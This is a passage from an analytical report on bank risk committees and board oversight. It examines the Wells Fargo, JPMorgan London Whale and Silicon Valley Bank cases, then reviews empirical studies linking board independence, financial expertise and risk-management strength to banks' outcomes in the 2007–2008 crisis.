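The board was also slow to act on its doubts. In December 2015 Hernandez and Stephen Sanger, the lead independent director, told Stumpf that Tolstedt could no longer lead the division. Two months later the board's pay committee accepted Stumpf's advice to treat her like the other senior executives, and she stayed in charge until July 2016. Wells Fargo's independent directors conceded that the board should have pushed harder to remove her, insisted on detailed plans from managers and centralized the bank's risk staff earlier.

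Critics could also object to the investigating committee's membership. Two of its four directors were Hernandez, who chaired the risk committee, and Sanger, who led the independent directors, so both helped to judge their own performance. The same four were to advise the board on shareholders' demands for derivative lawsuits, in which a company sues its own directors or officers. Their law firm had not worked on the matter before, which was some protection, and managers did not see the findings until two days before publication.

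Others later judged some executives more harshly than the directors had. Their report mainly describes Loughlin as having too little authority, though the board did cut his pay. In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined him $1.25 million for misconduct that it said had allowed the abuses to continue for years. The directors also found that Tim Sloan, who succeeded Stumpf as chief executive in October 2016, had little direct involvement before late 2015. But Senator Elizabeth Warren (2018) told the Fed's chair that Sloan was "deeply implicated" in the bank's misconduct and urged the Fed to keep its penalties in place until the board replaced him.

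### What regulators had already told the bank

The Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee reviewed about 330,000 pages of records from the bank, its directors and its regulators. They found that the Fed had identified basic weaknesses in the bank's management of compliance risk by the end of 2012. In November 2013 the Fed gave the board 60 days to produce a plan to strengthen risk management. It rejected the first version and approved a later one in December 2014, but a year after that it complained that problems such as sales practices were signs of deeper flaws in the bank's culture and organization.

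These private warnings concerned weak systems, and before 2015 they don't seem to have mentioned fake accounts specifically. The Fed addressed several of the letters to Stumpf, so it is unclear how soon other directors read them. A public order from July 2011 was a clearer warning. In it, the Fed penalized a former Wells Fargo subsidiary where sales pressure led employees to falsify borrowers' incomes and steer borrowers into subprime loans. In October 2016 the Fed told the board that the causes of the two scandals were "extremely similar."

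Regulators also missed chances to act. In 2010 the OCC discussed about 700 employee complaints of gaming with senior managers but did not make the bank investigate further. The OCC's later review found that its examiners had not followed agency policy on telling the board about the changes they were demanding. The Fed found no comparable weakness in how Wells Fargo managed credit and market risk. The bank's risk committee may therefore have been better at overseeing loans and trading than the conduct of branch staff, and the scandal is weak evidence about how well it handled the risks that caused the 2008 crisis.

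Both parties criticized the bank. In a series of reports, Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee accused the Obama administration and the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) of obstructing their inquiry. The third report, *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), was nonetheless about the "failures and structural deficiencies" at Wells Fargo itself.

### The order of February 2018

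On 2 February 2018 the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, but it had to stay under the cap until it improved its governance and risk management. The Fed made every director sign the order and announced that the bank would replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that the order itself did not require those departures and calls the action unprecedented.

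The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) says the bank had no effective system for managing all its key risks, which stopped serious problems from reaching the board. The Fed accepted much of the directors' account of missing information but still blamed them. In *Performance of the Wells Fargo & Company Directors* (2018), Michael Gibson, the Fed's head of supervision, told the board that its oversight had fallen short of what the Fed expected. He cited the directors' own finding that managers had given them vague assurances without concrete plans, and wrote that they should have received better ones. This expectation is close to the legal duty to monitor, which covers both having a working reporting system and reading the reports.

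Gibson also wrote separately to Stumpf and Sanger. Gibson (2018) wrote in *Accountability as Lead Independent Director of Wells Fargo & Company* that Sanger had been responsible in that role for helping the other outside directors form "an independent view of the state of the firm and its management."

### What outside pressure achieved

The board took most of its big steps soon after people outside the bank acted. It added sales practices to its list of risks because of the newspaper articles, and the Los Angeles lawsuit led Hernandez to demand a full explanation. Five days after the September 2016 settlements became public, the bank announced that it would end sales goals in its branches.

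Managers had recommended no pay cuts for 2014, and for 2015 they proposed cutting the incentive pay of some people below the top level by 1% to 3%. After the settlements, the board took back or canceled more than $180 million in pay, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt, mostly in shares and options. It also dismissed five executives of the retail division for cause, including Tolstedt and Russ Anderson.

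Even then, the board struggled to get the bank's risk management fixed. The Fed found the bank's first plans under the 2018 order too incomplete to evaluate, and two years after the order the bank still had no acceptable plan. A CFPB official told the House Financial Services Committee staff that the bank often sent in a "plan for a plan." A lack of information no longer explains the delay, because the board now knew what had gone wrong, had many new members and had paid for a much larger risk staff. The committee staff thought key leaders were more interested in getting the cap lifted than in fixing the weaknesses behind it.

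The directors awarded Sloan $18.4 million for 2018, including a $2 million bonus. The Fed responded publicly that it expected boards to hold managers accountable, and Sloan announced his resignation within two weeks. A year later two more directors left, days before they were due to testify to Congress, as reported in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Two Wells Fargo Board Members Resign in Response to Congressional Pressure*. One was the board's chair, Elizabeth Duke, a former Fed governor who had been on the committee that investigated the scandal.

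The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the growth cap on 3 June 2025, after outside reviewers and its own staff had examined the bank's changes. The cap had been in place for seven years and four months. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after a second outside review.

The cap probably worked better than the earlier letters because it was public, it cost the bank business while it lasted, and the bank could not end it by promising to improve. But its effect is hard to separate from the effects of a changed board and a new chief executive, Charles Scharf, who arrived in October 2019. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited managers, the board and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The repair took more than thirteen years, counting from the Fed's first findings in December 2012.

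## JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank: losses at banks that had risk committees

At Wells Fargo, managers withheld figures from the directors, and the abuses involved branch staff, not trading or lending. JPMorgan Chase and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) are stronger tests of risk committees, because both banks had one and lost billions of dollars on the kind of financial risks that such committees exist to watch. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012 and survived. SVB failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and its customers withdrew their money. Both banks had internal measures that pointed to the danger in advance, and both changed how they calculated risk when the results exceeded their limits.

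### JPMorgan's derivatives trades

The loss came from JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London, one of whom rivals nicknamed the London Whale, built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) is a bipartisan staff report. It found that one of the bank's own risk gauges had projected in February 2012 that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. A key risk manager dismissed the warning as "garbage." The trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

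JPMorgan also broke its risk limits hundreds of times. The bank changed how it measured the risk, and approval for the changes went up to Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*. Raising a limit leaves a record that someone chose to accept more risk. A new model can allow the same increase in risk while looking like a technical improvement, and sometimes it is one, so a director needs to understand the model to object.

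JPMorgan managers pressed traders to understate losses by about $660 million over several months, so some of the information was wrong from the start. But many accurate warnings reached people who could have acted on them. Dawn reported that senior managers heard about the bad bets for months and did little to limit them. The bank also sent its regulator, the OCC, reports showing that it had broken its risk limits. OCC officials told the Senate that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag.

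JPMorgan's managers gave a somewhat different diagnosis. In JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), they told investors that the Chief Investment Office's "judgment, execution and escalation" had been poor in the first quarter of 2012. Their complaint about escalation was that the office had failed to report problems to people with more authority. Their final report, in January 2013, added that Dimon should have "better tested" what his executives told him, but that he was right to rely on them to raise their concerns.

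A committee of JPMorgan's directors reviewed the board's part in the losses and largely cleared it, concluding that the facts did not imply that the board's practices had fallen "below the standard required of directors" or had caused the losses. Harvey Pitt, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Fortune (2013) that he was skeptical, because hiring outside law firms did not make the reports any less biased if JPMorgan's employees were directing the work.

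JPMorgan Chase told investors that its full board had nevertheless approved all of the review committee's recommendations for changing how the board oversaw risk. That is consistent with the directors' judgment of their own conduct, since a board can improve on practices that already met its legal duties. It also means that directors can meet those duties without restraining a bank. The Los Angeles Times (2013) quoted Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, suggesting that the largest banks may be "too big to manage and too big to regulate too." If he was right, a better risk committee might not have helped much.

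### SVB's bet on interest rates

SVB served technology companies and their investors, who had a lot of cash during the boom of 2020 and 2021. Its assets grew by 271% in the three years to the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the banking industry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

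SVB invested much of the money in government-backed mortgage bonds, many with ten years or more to run. These bonds carry little risk of default but lose market value when interest rates rise. The bank classified most of its bonds as "held to maturity," which let it value them in its accounts at roughly what it had paid. Those bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut their market value by about 6%.

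On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed the bank that morning.

### What the risk committee knew

SVB measured its exposure to interest rates in two ways. The first projected its interest income over the next year, which managers expected to rise with rates because the bank paid no interest on many deposits. The second, economic value of equity (EVE), estimated the value of the bank's assets minus its liabilities, and how much a change in rates would reduce that value. Only EVE showed the risk from the long-term bonds.

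SVB broke its EVE limits on and off from 2017. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept used only the income measure, tested only against a gradual fall in rates. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its published review of the failure, found that reports of the EVE breaches had gone to the board's risk committee. It found no evidence that the full board knew, so the most important warning seems to have stopped with the committee.

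The bank's supervisors examined the board in early 2022 and told it in a letter that May that its oversight was inadequate. The letter, which became public after the failure, said that the board lacked members with experience of managing risk at a large financial institution (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, 2023). The risk committee had never met the CRO without other managers in the room, and it relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance. It therefore lost most of the benefit of having the CRO report to it directly.

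The examiners also found that the committee received limited and inconsistent reports and did not press managers for better ones. Internal auditors had left the bank's risk staff out of their plans for 2020 and 2021. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review.

Inexperience may explain why the committee did not see how much the bond portfolio could lose, but it's a weaker excuse for ignoring the limits. Limits exist partly so that directors can notice trouble without understanding the model behind them. SVB's treasury policy required a plan to reduce the risk after a breach of this kind. The bank's officers never produced one, and a director could have asked to see it without knowing any bond mathematics.

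SVB had also tried to comply with the stricter rules for large banks. It hired consultants in 2020 to find where its practices fell short, then spent more than a year on a program to close the gaps. Supervisors concluded that the program was ineffective, and a second assessment in August 2022 still found gaps. The Fed's reviewers thought the bank had treated the work as a compliance exercise and had paid less attention to its actual risks.

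### How changing an assumption reduced the measured risk

In April 2022 SVB changed its EVE model to assume that depositors would leave their money at the bank longer. A bank whose depositors stay can keep paying them low rates after market rates rise, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 with a duration of five years, and deposits of 90, which leaves 10 for shareholders. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the assets lose about 5. The loss to shareholders then depends on how long the model assumes depositors will stay.

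| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Benefit from cheap deposits | Loss to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| None, because depositors can leave at once | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

If the bank had a limit of 2, changing the assumption from three years to five would move it from breaching the limit to being well within it, even if it sold no bonds. The last row is closer to what happened to SVB in March 2023.

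SVB based its new assumption on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Fed's reviewers considered the assumption poorly supported because many of the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data, and rising rates give depositors more reason to move their money. The bank was also removing hedges against higher rates because its managers had become more worried that rates would fall.

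SVB treated its liquidity in much the same way. From July 2022 the bank had to hold enough cash and assets it could easily sell to survive 30 days of stress, and it repeatedly failed its own test. At the end of August the shortfall was about $18 billion. In October managers adopted milder assumptions about customers drawing on their credit lines, which cut the amount the bank needed by about $8 billion, and about payments during the day, which cut it by about $5 billion. The Fed could not establish why managers made the changes, but it noted that they coincided with severe shortfalls.

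Unlike with EVE, the directors also got the facts about liquidity late. Managers' updates to the board did not properly highlight the problem until November 2022. The directors then had about four months, but the papers for their January and February meetings contain no sign that they were giving more thought to the restructuring that the bank attempted in March.

Supervisors were slow too. They accepted the bank's description of the 30-day shortfall as "operational," although it was apparently a breach of Regulation YY. After downgrading the bank in August 2022, they began drafting an agreement that would have required it to fix its risk management. The Federal Reserve and California's regulator were still revising the draft when SVB failed.

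### Eight months without a chief risk officer

Gregory Becker, SVB's chief executive, indicated in February 2022 that he intended to replace the chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, and she left in April. The bank did not fill the post until December. In the meantime a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the department. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation of Regulation YY, but chose not to because SVB was looking for a replacement.

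SVB made its most costly decisions before the vacancy. In the first three quarters of 2021, while Izurieta was in office, it bought $32.7 billion more in long-term bonds than prudent limits would have allowed, according to an expert witness for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). By the time she left, the bank had been breaking its EVE limits for years. During the vacancy, it also canceled hedges and softened its liquidity test.

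People disagree about whether the bank had effective risk leadership even before the vacancy. Supervisors and the bank concluded that Izurieta lacked the experience for a large institution, and a federal judge later wrote that she had "virtually abdicated" her role. Her lawyers told Claims Journal (2025) that she had given sound advice and that it was "outrageous" to sue her.

### What the courts have found

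In January 2025, the FDIC sued six of SVB's former executives, including Izurieta, and 11 of its former directors. It accused them of "egregious mismanagement" and objected to a $294 million dividend that the bank paid to its parent company in December 2022. Judge Noël Wise allowed the case to proceed in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure*, 2025). The case was still pending at the end of August 2026 (Stempel, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*, 2026).

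A separate case has produced the most detailed findings so far. A trust that took over the parent company's claims sought $1.71 billion that the parent had deposited at the bank. The FDIC replied that the parent owed it more than that for damage the parent's people had done. Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled before trial that the officers could not rely on the business judgment rule, which protects directors in California from liability for many decisions that turn out badly. Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) explains that this let the court judge the officers by ordinary negligence, a lower standard than gross negligence.

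The officers' testimony did not help the trust. SVB's former finance chief, Daniel Beck, acknowledged that the bank had taken sustained "excessive risks" by its own definition, according to Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*. Law360's *Silicon Valley Bank Ignored BlackRock's Advice, Judge Hears* reported that the former treasurer admitted the bank had disregarded BlackRock's advice to hold fewer long-term mortgage bonds.

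Freeman ruled for the FDIC on 28 August 2026. She accepted an estimate that mismanagement of the bonds had cost the bank at least $4.52 billion. According to Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit*, she also found that members of the parent's finance, risk and compensation committees knew of the continuous EVE breaches and failed to "effectively challenge" managers. The officers said they had doubted the model behind the EVE figures, but she considered this a pretext.

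This revises the Fed's 2023 account, which emphasized that managers had not properly informed the full board. The directors on the risk committee had the relevant fact about interest rates and did not act on it. Better reporting to the committee would have helped little unless it also made members more willing to confront managers.

Freeman's explanation for the officers' conduct fits the theory that shareholders can gain from risks that others bear. She found that the officers sacrificed the interests of the bank and its depositors to raise the parent company's short-term income and share price, and that the compensation committee encouraged them by tying pay to those results. Beck received his largest ever cash bonus, about $1.4 million, in 2021. But the gamble eventually turned out badly for the parent's shareholders too.

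The ruling has limits as evidence about directors. They were not defendants, so it did not settle their liability, and the trust may appeal. Freeman also found that the directors had not been grossly negligent in approving the dividend, which followed an earlier policy and stayed within the bank's limits. Shareholders are suing too. Their lawyers say in BLB&G's *In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation* that a judge refused to dismiss any of the defendants in June 2025 and let the shareholders add claims against the auditor, KPMG, in August 2026.

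### The limits of learning from failures

Investigators can read emails and question witnesses under oath, so they can trace a warning from the person who wrote it to the person who ignored it. A statistical study could not have established that SVB's EVE reports stopped at the risk committee. But an account of one bank's failure is weak evidence about why banks fail in general.

Investigators study banks that got into trouble, and those banks alone can't show whether a lack of financial expertise on the risk committee makes failure more likely. Suppose 5 out of 100 banks fail, and 4 of those 5 had no financial expert on their risk committee. If 76 of the 95 surviving banks had no expert either, the share is 80% in both groups, and expertise made no difference to a bank's chance of failing. Fifth Third did not fail, although several members of its risk committee came from outside finance.

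SVB had 31 unresolved criticisms from supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Uninsured deposits made up 94% of its total deposits, against an average of 41% at other large banks. But its main capital ratio was 12%, against an average of 10%, so a director who looked only at that figure would have felt reassured.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The risk gauge at JPMorgan is famous because its reading came so close to the eventual loss. A large bank has many gauges, and a manager who has seen them give false alarms may have reason to doubt the next warning. Nine days before SVB failed, 12 stock analysts rated its shares a "buy," 11 a "hold" and one a "sell." Supervisors had rated its liquidity "strong" until August 2022.

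Documents from the time partly correct for hindsight. Supervisors criticized SVB's risk committee in writing more than nine months before the failure, and the bank set the EVE limits itself, so investigators did not invent either standard afterward. The investigators also had their own interests in the findings. JPMorgan's directors were judging themselves, and the FDIC was defending a claim for $1.71 billion. The Fed was reviewing its own work, although three of its four main findings about SVB were criticisms of the Fed.

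Evidence that a committee prevented a disaster is hard to find. If directors refuse to let a bank buy more bonds, there is no loss to investigate, and outsiders may never hear about the decision. Secrecy rules make such evidence even harder to find. The supervisors' letter to SVB's board was strictly confidential and carried a warning of criminal penalties for unauthorized disclosure. The Fed released it because the bank had failed. If the directors had responded by forcing managers to sell bonds, and SVB had survived, the letter would probably still be secret and the risk committee would have received no public credit.

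The best way to judge how much money directors saved by blocking a trade is to look at what happened to other banks that made similar trades. Even the minutes of the meeting would not show the amount, because the trade might have turned out well.

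## Studies comparing banks before and during the crisis

The financial crisis hit hundreds of banks at about the same time, so researchers could compare banks that had different boards and risk staff when it began. If outside oversight restrained dangerous risk-taking, banks with more outside oversight should have taken less risk before the crisis and lost less during it.

In most of these studies, researchers record each bank's governance at the end of 2006 and estimate how closely it was related to the bank's share returns or loan losses over the next two years, after adjusting for differences such as size and capital. Because they record governance first, the crisis losses cannot have caused it. But some other feature of a bank, such as its appetite for risk, could explain both its governance and its losses.

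### Independent boards and shareholders' losses

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, studied 296 banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. The average firm's shares lost 29% between January 2007 and September 2008, just before the largest government bailouts. Compared with other firms in the same country, those with a share of independent directors ten percentage points higher had returns about four percentage points lower.

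Erkens and colleagues tested an obvious explanation, that independent directors had encouraged managers to take more risk. They measured risk before the crisis by the volatility of each firm's shares and by a Moody's estimate of its chance of defaulting within a year. Neither measure had a reliable relationship with board independence, so independent directors don't seem to have increased risk, or to have reduced it as Congress would have hoped. Firms with more of their shares held by institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, had taken more risk by both measures and lost more in the crisis.

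During the crisis, 57 of the firms sold new shares, raising about 2% of their assets on average. Firms whose boards were more independent raised more. When Erkens and colleagues left out those 57 firms, the estimated relationship between board independence and returns shrank by almost three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

Selling new shares can make a bank safer but hurt its existing shareholders. For example, a bank might owe its creditors 100 and have assets that are equally likely to end up worth 130 or 90. It could sell new shares for 10 and keep the money in cash.

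| | No new shares | New shares sold for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets if things go well | 130 | 140 |
| Assets if things go badly | 90 | 100 |
| Creditors receive, on average | 95 | 100 |
| New shareholders' stake is worth | – | 10 |
| Existing shareholders' stake is worth | 15 | 10 |

The new shareholders get shares worth what they paid. The existing shareholders lose 5 and the creditors gain 5, because the new money covers the loss the creditors would have suffered in the bad case. If the creditors are insured depositors, the gain goes to the deposit insurance fund. A board that sells shares in these conditions is therefore protecting the fund at its existing shareholders' expense, rather than gambling at the fund's expense. Other banks and borrowers may also benefit if the sale prevents a failure that would have spread.

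Market prices suggest that something like this happened. Over the three days around an announcement of new shares, the firm's existing shares fell by about 2.3% more than the world market, while the annual cost of insuring its debt against default fell by about 0.04 percentage points more than an index of such costs. The fall in the insurance cost is small, but it matters because a firm that announces it needs money is also revealing bad news, which would normally make its debt look riskier.

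Erkens and colleagues also matched each firm that sold shares with one that had performed similarly until then. Only one of the 57 sellers disappeared from the stock market during the crisis, compared with six of the matched firms. The sellers' shares did no better than the matched firms' through the end of 2009, so the added safety does not seem to have made up for what the sales cost shareholders. Government rescues may have hidden some of the benefit of selling shares by saving firms that had not raised money themselves.

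This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. With the 57 firms removed, the estimate is so imprecise that the true relationship could still be as strong as in the full sample. Firms that sold shares were also likely to be in trouble already, so leaving them out removes many of the largest losses, whatever caused them. The study also counted any director who wasn't a full-time employee as independent, which could include a consultant to the bank or a relative of the chief executive.

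Banks whose boards were more independent also reported larger writedowns, which are reductions in the stated value of a firm's assets. Their assets may have been worse, or independent directors may have made managers admit losses sooner. A bank that writes down its assets promptly looks weaker than one that hides its losses, although supervisors and creditors would prefer to know about the losses.

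### Shareholder-friendly boards and financial experts

*The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) studied large banks in many countries and used a commercial governance rating to identify shareholder-friendly boards. A board can be independent of managers without being especially attentive to shareholders. Banks with shareholder-friendly boards had worse share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They had not been less risky before the crisis, and they cut lending more during it.

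This is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks got into trouble because their boards neglected shareholders. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that shareholder-friendly boards pushed managers to take risks that looked profitable in advance but turned out badly. However, these banks didn't look clearly riskier by the usual measures in 2006, so the extra risk is partly inferred from the losses. Those measures may have missed it, as they can in a calm year. The board rating also reflected general ideas about good governance at any company and wasn't designed to measure how well a board oversaw a bank's risks.

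After the crisis, many reformers wanted more directors who understood finance. By one count, only two of JPMorgan's 12 independent directors had financial expertise at the start of the crisis. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it.

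The 2010 working version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?*, covered commercial banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets. Financial experts included people who worked at financial firms, finance chiefs and accountants at other companies, professional investors, and professors of subjects such as finance or accounting. On average they made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the banks had no experts among their independent directors.

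A one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of experts was associated with a further 5% fall in a bank's stock during 2007 and 2008, when the average fall was 40%. After Minton and colleagues adjusted for real estate loans, mortgage securities and reliance on deposits, the relationship disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger half of the banks, those with more than about $3 billion in assets.

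Among those larger banks, the ones with more experts also tended to have less capital. Across the full sample, banks with more experts had more volatile shares before the crisis and higher returns in 2006. The experts seem to have supported strategies that shareholders liked at the time. According to the abstract of the published study, the results are not explained by powerful chief executives picking friendly experts to approve whatever they wanted.

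These findings fit the theory that shareholders profit from risks whose losses fall partly on others. They count against the view that bank boards failed mainly because they didn't understand finance. Still, a bank that already wanted to take more risk might have recruited experts to help it do so, and Minton and colleagues acknowledge that such banks could have done even worse without them. An accounting professor would count as an expert in this study but probably not under Regulation YY, so the study tests the rule's expert requirement only indirectly.

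The American evidence on independence is inconsistent. In the working version of their paper, Minton and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards had less volatile shares, whereas Erkens and colleagues found no reliable difference. Banks with more independent boards were also more likely to receive money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the government's main bank rescue fund. They may have needed it more, or their directors may have been more willing to accept capital, as independent directors seem to have been in the international study.

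Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that among 372 American banks, those with more independent boards had worse returns, but the result was weak and did not hold in every comparison. They also cite a study of about 300 American banks by Marcia Cornett and two colleagues that found the opposite. Differences in the samples and in how independence was defined may explain some of the disagreement, but independence alone does not predict how a bank will fare.

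### When outside directors can learn enough to help

The banks in these studies largely chose their own boards, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of outside directors. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010), uses a change in the law to reduce this problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the stock exchange rules that followed it made many ordinary companies add outside directors, partly to fill their audit committees. Companies that already met the rules had less reason to change. Comparing the two groups shows what happened when companies added outsiders because they had to, rather than because they expected to benefit.

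Duchin and his colleagues then separated companies by how easily an outsider could learn about them. They judged this by how many stock analysts followed each company, how much the analysts' profit forecasts differed, and how wrong the forecasts were. A company with many analysts who make similar and accurate forecasts is probably easy for a new director to understand. Adding outside directors improved performance at these companies and made it worse at companies that were hard to understand. The average effect across all companies was close to zero.

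That pattern fits the theories in which outside directors depend on managers for information, and it may help explain why studies of independence disagree. If independence helps at some companies and hurts at others, the average effect depends on which companies a study samples. Banks with complicated trading positions are among the hardest companies to understand from outside, so adding independent directors might do little good there unless someone inside can give them reliable facts.

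The study is a limited guide to banks because it measured companies' performance, not their risk of disaster. Companies that had to change their audit committees may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their later performance. But the study is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of banks in 2006, because the law gave companies a reason to change their boards that had little to do with their own plans.

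### The Risk Management Index

If directors need a reliable source inside the bank, the standing of its risk officer should matter. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built a six-item Risk Management Index to measure the risk officer's standing and the quality of the board's oversight. They collected the data by hand from the public filings of 72 bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007.

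| Item | What it records |
|---|---|
| CRO present | Whether an officer is responsible for risk across the whole company |
| CRO is an executive | Whether that person is an executive officer |
| CRO in the top five | Whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives |
| CRO's relative pay | The CRO's pay, excluding shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay |
| Experienced committee | Whether at least one independent director on the committee overseeing risk has worked in banking or finance |
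| Active committee | Whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks that year |

Four of the six items concern the CRO. The pay ratio leaves out the CRO's shares and options because these could give the CRO a reason to welcome risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the items into one score using principal component analysis, which weights the items so that the score captures as much of their shared variation across banks as possible. This meant they didn't have to judge for themselves whether, say, the CRO's rank matters twice as much as an extra committee meeting. But the weights don't depend on which items reduce risk, and a higher score doesn't show which items are responsible for any reduction.

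Some of the index's items are rough measures. Companies had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and most CROs were not among them. Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that a CRO outside the top five earned just under the fifth-highest amount. They also counted executives with titles such as chief credit officer as CROs if the job covered the whole company. The committee they measured could be a combined audit and risk committee, so the index does not test whether banks need a separate risk committee.

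Wells Fargo had the highest average score for 2005 and 2006, at 1.27, although no one there yet held the title of CRO. JPMorgan was also near the top, at 1.18. Citigroup, which needed several rounds of government help, scored 0.48. Corus Bankshares had the lowest score, 0.14, and its bank failed in 2009. These scores fit the banks' experience in the crisis quite well, but they did not predict Wells Fargo's sales abuses or JPMorgan's later derivatives losses. A powerful risk officer and an active committee may restrain ordinary lending risks without catching misconduct in branches or a badly supervised trading office.

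### What the index predicted

Banks with higher scores before the crisis did better in 2007 and 2008 on several measures. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher had about 11% lower tail risk. If a typical bank's shares lost about 7.7% on its worst days, the higher-scoring bank's shares lost about 6.9%. Its nonperforming loans were also lower by roughly half a percent of assets, and its annual share return was about nine percentage points higher. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against taking the sizes of these effects too literally, since they come from a small group of banks in two extraordinary years.

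The relationship with tail risk also appeared over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, though it was smaller in comparisons between banks, at about 5%. Banks with higher scores earned more on their assets both in ordinary years and in the crisis, but their shares did better only in the crisis. Investors therefore don't seem to have rewarded strong controls in good times, which could make a CRO's job harder when rivals are reporting higher profits.

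It's less clear how the controls worked. Banks with higher scores appeared at first to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but that relationship was no longer statistically significant after Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted more carefully for the very large holdings of the biggest banks. Strong risk staff may have improved other decisions, such as which loans to make. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study by Benjamin Keys and colleagues that found lower default rates on mortgages from lenders that paid their risk managers relatively well.

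The test most relevant to risk committees is the one in which Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with two measures, one for the CRO's relative pay and one for the committee's experience and activity. In the crisis, committee oversight seemed to account for most of the index's relationship with nonperforming loans, tail risk and share returns, while the CRO's relative pay was more closely related to profits. But over the longer period, only the CRO's pay was related to tail risk, and neither measure was related to it when each bank was compared with itself over time. This is encouraging evidence for active committees with experienced members, but it depends heavily on the two crisis years.

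It also seems to conflict with the finding that financial experts increased risk. Perhaps an expert on a risk committee behaves differently from an expert on the wider board, who may spend more time advising on profitable strategies. Banks with more finance-experienced directors on their boards did have lower index scores. Ellul and Yerramilli think these banks may have relied on those directors instead of strong internal controls, although banks that wanted to take more risk could also have wanted financial experts and weak controls.

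### The problem of cautious banks

A bank whose managers dislike risk may hire a powerful chief risk officer, hold frequent committee meetings and also make safer loans. Its controls could then look effective even if they did not reduce its risk.

Suppose 50 banks are cautious and 50 are bold. In a crisis, cautious banks lose 10% and bold banks lose 30%, whatever controls they have. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have strong controls, banks with strong controls lose 14% on average and banks with weak controls lose 26%. A researcher who could not tell which banks were cautious might conclude that strong controls cut losses by 12 percentage points. But a law that forced the other 40 bold banks to adopt strong controls would not reduce their losses.

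The bias can also make controls look less useful than they are, because a bank that plans to take large risks may invest in strong controls to manage them. Banks with less capital and larger derivatives businesses did tend to have higher index scores. Before any adjustment for such differences, the index had almost no relationship with tail risk in the following year.

To see which kind of bank was more common, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which caused bank shares to fall sharply. If banks chose controls to match their risks, those that suffered most should have strengthened their controls more than other banks afterwards. They did not, and their scores stayed lower on average over the following decade. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and Stulz found that the banks that did worst in 1998 also tended to do worst in 2007 and 2008. Attitudes to risk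 seem to last a long time at some banks, so the cautious-bank explanation is a serious one.

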